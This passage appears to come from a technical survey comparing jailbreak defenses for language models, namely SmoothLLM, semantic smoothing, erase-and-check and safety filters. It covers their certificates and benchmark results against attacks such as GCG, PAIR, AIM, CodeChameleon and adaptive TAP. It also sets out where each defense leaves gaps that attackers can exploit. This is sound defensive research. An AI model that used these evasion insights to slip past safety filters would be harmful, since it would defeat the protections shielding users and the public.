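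Different rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling damages a GCG suffix but barely changes a PAIR prompt, whereas a summary may drop the fictional story that makes a PAIR prompt work. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. It learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and lighter changes for harmless prompts. The table shows results for Vicuna-13B, with both attacks run directly against the defended model. AutoDAN here is the version that evolves whole prompts.

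| Defense | Instruction following | AlpacaEval | PAIR success | AutoDAN success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 86.9% | 76% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 18.7% | 58.7% | 48% | 56% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 44.2% | 84.4% | 34% | 42% |

The network's training data included other prompts from the instruction-following test and other PAIR attacks, so AlpacaEval and AutoDAN are the fairer tests. Semantic smoothing did better than SmoothLLM on both and recovered nearly all the lost quality, but AutoDAN still succeeded on 42% of requests.

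The rewriting also gave some evidence about why GCG works. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, the suffix disappeared from only 17. In the other 83 it became a readable instruction, for example about the tone or format of the answer. People who saw one of the model's responses and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching prompt 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some of the gibberish apparently has a meaning that affects the model's response and that a faithful paraphrase can preserve.

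### Adaptive attacks and later tests

GCG needs gradients, which it cannot compute through random sampling and a vote. Robey and colleagues state as a formal result that GCG therefore cannot attack SmoothLLM adaptively. They still tried averaging the gradients over the altered copies, as Athalye and colleagues had done for randomized image defenses. This failed because changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different numbers of tokens and their gradients did not line up.

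They then built a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM that replaces random tokens instead of characters, which keeps all the copies the same length. They ran GCG on the stand-in and submitted the resulting suffixes to the real defense. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones.

The test shows that one reasonable adaptive attack fails, but it is weak evidence about others. A suffix that survives token replacement may not survive typos, because a single wrong character can split one token into several. The attack may have failed because token replacement was a poor stand-in for typos, even if suffixes that survive typos exist. An attacker could also select suffixes without gradients, by testing how well they work after the character changes themselves, and the formal result does not rule this out.

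PAIR needs no gradients, so researchers can run it against SmoothLLM directly. When Lin and colleagues did so, its success rate on Vicuna was 60%, compared with 52% for PAIR prompts written for the undefended model. The rates on the three other models rose by two to six percentage points. Most of the successful attacks did not depend on adapting PAIR to the defense.

Lin and colleagues also reran the GCG test and got weaker results than the original ones. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate from 49.4% to 0.8% on Llama 2 and from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna, but only from 19.4% to 12.0% on the newer Qwen2.5-7B. Instruction-following scores fell by about half on all three models. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival defense and had no reason to look for SmoothLLM's best settings, but Ji and colleagues had also measured a loss of quality. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several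 fluent strategies, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate from 80% to 52% on Vicuna, but only from 60% to 53% on Qwen2.5. It did not reduce the average success rate of the semantic jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected, which across six models was 15% with the defense and 13% without it.

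## Erase-and-check, and the three defenses tested side by side

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that a suffix stops working once enough of its characters change, which a defender cannot check for suffixes that don't exist yet. Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), needs no assumption about how a suffix works. Its certificate covers every suffix up to a fixed length, including those tailored to the defense.

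### The procedure and its guarantee

The defender chooses a safety filter and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. If the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts as harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. Otherwise the chatbot receives the prompt unchanged, so erase-and-check does not make its answers worse the way SmoothLLM does.

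Suppose an attacker appends three gibberish tokens to a harmful request R, and d is 5. The filter checks R with all three extra tokens, then with two, one and none, and then checks R without its last token and without its last two. The fourth of these six texts is R itself, so if the filter flags R as harmful, the defense rejects the prompt whatever the three tokens were.

The general proof is just as short. If a suffix *s* has m tokens and m is at most d, erasing the last m tokens leaves exactly the original request. The defense therefore flags the attacked prompt at least as often as the filter flags the request alone:

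Pr[erase-and-check flags R + *s*] ≥ Pr[filter flags R], for every *s* of at most d tokens.

The inequality also holds on average over a set of requests, and for filters whose answers vary at random. A defender can find the certified detection rate by measuring how often the filter catches plain harmful requests, without running any attack.

### Why one flag is enough

Many certified defenses take a majority vote over altered copies of the input, as SmoothLLM does. Kumar and colleagues showed that voting over the erased versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. With d = 20, the filter checks 21 texts. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of those texts still contain part of it, and an attacker who gets the filter to pass all 11 wins the vote. The real limit is often lower, because a harmful request missing its last few words may look harmless and give the attacker another vote.

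Erase-and-check can reject a prompt on a single flag without helping attackers, because their only goal is to get harmful prompts accepted. An image classifier has to resist attempts to change any label to any other, but hardly anyone would add a suffix to a harmless prompt to get it rejected.

Erase-and-check rejects more harmless prompts than a single check would, because one false alarm among the d + 1 checks is enough to reject a prompt. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a frozen program?" can leave "How do I kill", which a filter might flag. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

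Kumar and colleagues built two filters and reduced this problem in both. They instructed the first, the chatbot model Llama 2, to answer "not harmful" whenever a text was unclear or incomplete. They trained the second, a much smaller language model called DistilBERT, to tell harmful requests from safe ones, using training data that included shortened versions of safe prompts labeled as safe.

### Additions elsewhere in the prompt

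An attacker may put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues extended the procedure to two wider cases by erasing more combinations of tokens. The same proof applies because one of the erased versions is still the original request, but the number of versions grows quickly. The table gives the number for a 20-token prompt when the defense erases up to six tokens.

| What the attacker adds | What the defense erases | Erased versions |
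|---|---|---|
| A suffix | The last tokens | 6 |
| One block of tokens anywhere | Every unbroken run of tokens | 105 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | Every combination of tokens | 60,459 |

For a 100-token prompt, the last figure would be about 1.3 billion. Even with DistilBERT and very short prompts, the widest version took 4.6 seconds per prompt to erase up to four tokens and 28 seconds to erase up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens in this way and included the case to show how far the method could extend.

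### Certified and measured results

The certified detection rate was 92% with Llama 2 on all 520 AdvBench requests, and 100% with DistilBERT on the 120 requests that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training data. These rates apply to all three kinds of addition and to any d. When the defense erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

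When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter on its own, 20-token suffixes got every harmful request past it. The same filter certifiably catches all 120 test requests when the defense also checks versions of each prompt with tokens erased.

They also proposed three faster variants without a certificate, which check a random sample of the erased versions or search for the best tokens to delete. These variants caught between 76% and 94% of these GCG attacks. The random variant caught more than 90% while checking only 30% of the erased versions. With a 20-token suffix, such a sample contains the original request only 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from versions that still had part of the suffix. Kumar and colleagues had tuned the suffixes against the filter alone. An attacker who also tuned the partial suffixes might reduce detection to about 30%.

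All these results come from narrow data. The harmful requests were from AdvBench, and ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which were simple questions about topics such as solar energy or Halloween. Every prompt had between 8 and 33 tokens. AdvBench is also repetitive. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AdvBench requests about bombs. DistilBERT was therefore probably trained on requests very similar to those in its test set.

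The false-alarm rate may also look more stable than it is because the safe prompts were short. Accuracy on safe prompts barely changed as d rose to 30, but the average safe prompt had only about 14 tokens. After erasing that many, there was usually nothing left to erase, so raising d further added few checks. On a prompt of several hundred tokens, the filter would run many more checks, each of which could raise a false alarm.

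### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only additions of up to d tokens, and many jailbreaks are far longer than the values Kumar and colleagues tested. Chu and colleagues found that plain harmful requests averaged 15 tokens and hand-written jailbreak prompts averaged 677. Attacks that start from hand-written templates averaged more than 300. A defender could raise d to 300 for suffixes, which would require 301 filter runs per prompt. But if a template puts text both before and after the request, the defense has to erase two blocks at once, which gives billions of combinations to check.

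Erase-and-check's guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the request itself. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or hides it in a story, deleting tokens won't restore the original wording. The filter may still detect the new version, but that isn't guaranteed.

The third gap is that the filter misses some requests even without a suffix. Llama 2, used as the filter, missed 8% of AdvBench this way. The chatbot may still refuse those requests, but GCG is good at defeating its refusals.

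The later paper *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee on how many attacks a filter misses, provided that future prompts come from the same mix as the labeled examples used to calibrate it. The guarantee can cover any form of attack in that mix, but it doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter. Kumar's certificate does, as long as the attacker adds only a few tokens and leaves the request unchanged.

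### The 2026 audit with semantic jailbreaks

In their August 2026 audit of six defenses, Pratap and colleagues examined what happens outside these limits. They counted a jailbreak as semantic only if it was fluent and contained no short stretch of tokens whose removal would make it harmless. By definition, then, the erase-and-check certificate covers none of these attacks, and the open question was whether the defense still helps against them.

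Before looking at the data, the researchers wrote down the results they expected if a defense's assumption failed. They predicted an attack success rate at or above the undefended one for SmoothLLM, and the same rate however many tokens were erased for erase-and-check. They then ran their 100 prompts, without adapting them to any defense, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A version of Llama Guard judged the responses, and three people checked some of its labels.

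| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defense. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so adding one could not increase their refusals.

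The largest change was the rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that random typos weaken refusals that are already borderline. Retokenization had a similar side effect on Vicuna in 2023. The rise on Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, but the audit compared 30 pairs of model and defense without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

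The erase-and-check results matched the prediction. The average success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens). But the audit did not test the procedure as Kumar and colleagues defined it. It erased three fixed fractions of the prompt instead of every number of tokens from 1 to d, and it describes the certificate as resting on a majority vote, which is not part of their definition.

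The way it counts failures is a bigger problem. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every erased version was unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defense missed. The original defense rejects a prompt if even one version is flagged, so it would have rejected all 283. The success rate also rose on three models, although a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model answer more of them. Random variation between runs might explain this, or the audit's version may have sent shortened prompts to the models. Either way, the rates in the last column are weak evidence about the original defense.

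### The three defenses on JailbreakBench

Chao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark gives a more direct comparison, though with older models. They tested all three defenses on the same 100 harmful requests, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Erase-and-check removed up to 20 tokens from the end and used Llama Guard as its filter. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped, and the perplexity filter used Llama-2-7B to compute perplexity.

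The four attacks were GCG, PAIR, AIM and prompt with random search. AIM is a popular hand-written role-play template. Prompt with random search combines a hand-written template with a suffix that a program improves by trying random changes. The table leaves out the combinations in which the attack succeeded 4% of the time or less without a defense.

| Attack | Model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
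|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 47% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 19% | 1% |
| AIM | Vicuna | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Random search | Vicuna | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |
| Random search | Llama-2 | 90% | 73% | 0% | 25% |
| Random search | GPT-3.5 | 93% | 61% | 4% | 8% |
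| Random search | GPT-4 | 78% | 70% | 56% | 10% |

Chao and colleagues concluded that the perplexity filter was effective only against GCG, and that erase-and-check was the most solid of the three. None of the defenses made Vicuna or Llama-2 refuse many more of 100 harmless requests on similar topics. The GPT rows are less reliable because OpenAI appears to have patched its models against the published GCG prompts around the time of the tests, which may explain some of the drop in those rows.

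Erase-and-check did worst against GCG on Vicuna, even though this is the one kind of attack its certificate covers. According to the proof, an attack whose suffix fits within the 20 tokens can get through only when the filter also misses the plain request. The remaining 17% therefore probably reflects requests that Llama Guard did not recognize as harmful, along with any suffixes that the defense split into more than 20 tokens. The benchmark's requests are more varied than those in AdvBench, on which Kumar and colleagues had certified 92% and 100%.

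By contrast, the defense did best against attacks that its certificate does not cover. AIM has no optimized suffix to erase, and its prompts averaged 383 tokens in the tests by Chu and colleagues. Removing 20 tokens cannot recover the plain request, so Llama Guard must have recognized nearly all of these prompts from the template and request together. Llama Guard itself probably accounts for most of the defense's success against AIM and PAIR, but Chao and colleagues did not test it without the erasing, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

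All of these figures come from transfer attacks, so they are only lower bounds on attack success. This kind of test is easy to pass. Chao and colleagues also tested a defense with no theory behind it, which gives each word a 5% chance of being replaced with a synonym. It cut the random-search attack's success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 2%, while erase-and-check cut it to 24%.

### Safety filters without erasing

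A larger study of filters on their own helps fill the gap. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks on seven models and placed each of six filters around the model. Five filters checked both the prompt and the response, and one checked only the prompt. The study used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, but did not include GCG or any of the three 2023 defenses.

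Llama Guard alone flagged 90% to 100% of the random-search prompts, which supports the view that the filter accounts for much of erase-and-check's success on JailbreakBench. It flagged 38% to 87% of PAIR prompts, depending on the target model. The two studies do not agree exactly. Erase-and-check should flag at least as many prompts as Llama Guard alone, because erasing can only add flags, yet a quarter of the random-search attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2 succeeded against it in the earlier study. Xin and colleagues ran the attacks on different requests, which may explain the difference.

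Their main finding was that at least one filter could detect nearly all the jailbreaks. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in a separate test. A filter that rejects everything will catch any attack. The better filters still did well, as the same test shows:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
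|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 99% | 14% |

o3 usually let through less than 5% of the jailbreaks, but it took about seven seconds per sample, while Llama Guard took a small fraction of a second. Some attacks disguised the request well enough to evade the faster filters. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, got past OpenAI's moderation filter 41% to 81% of the time, although these figures include attempts that failed to jailbreak the model.

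Xin and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack. They took TAP, a method similar to PAIR that discards unpromising prompts early, and had it keep revising until the response also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised its success rate against the filter from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The researchers see this as evidence that filters make attacks take more effort, but the increase was modest, from an average of 2.0 rounds of revision to 3.4.
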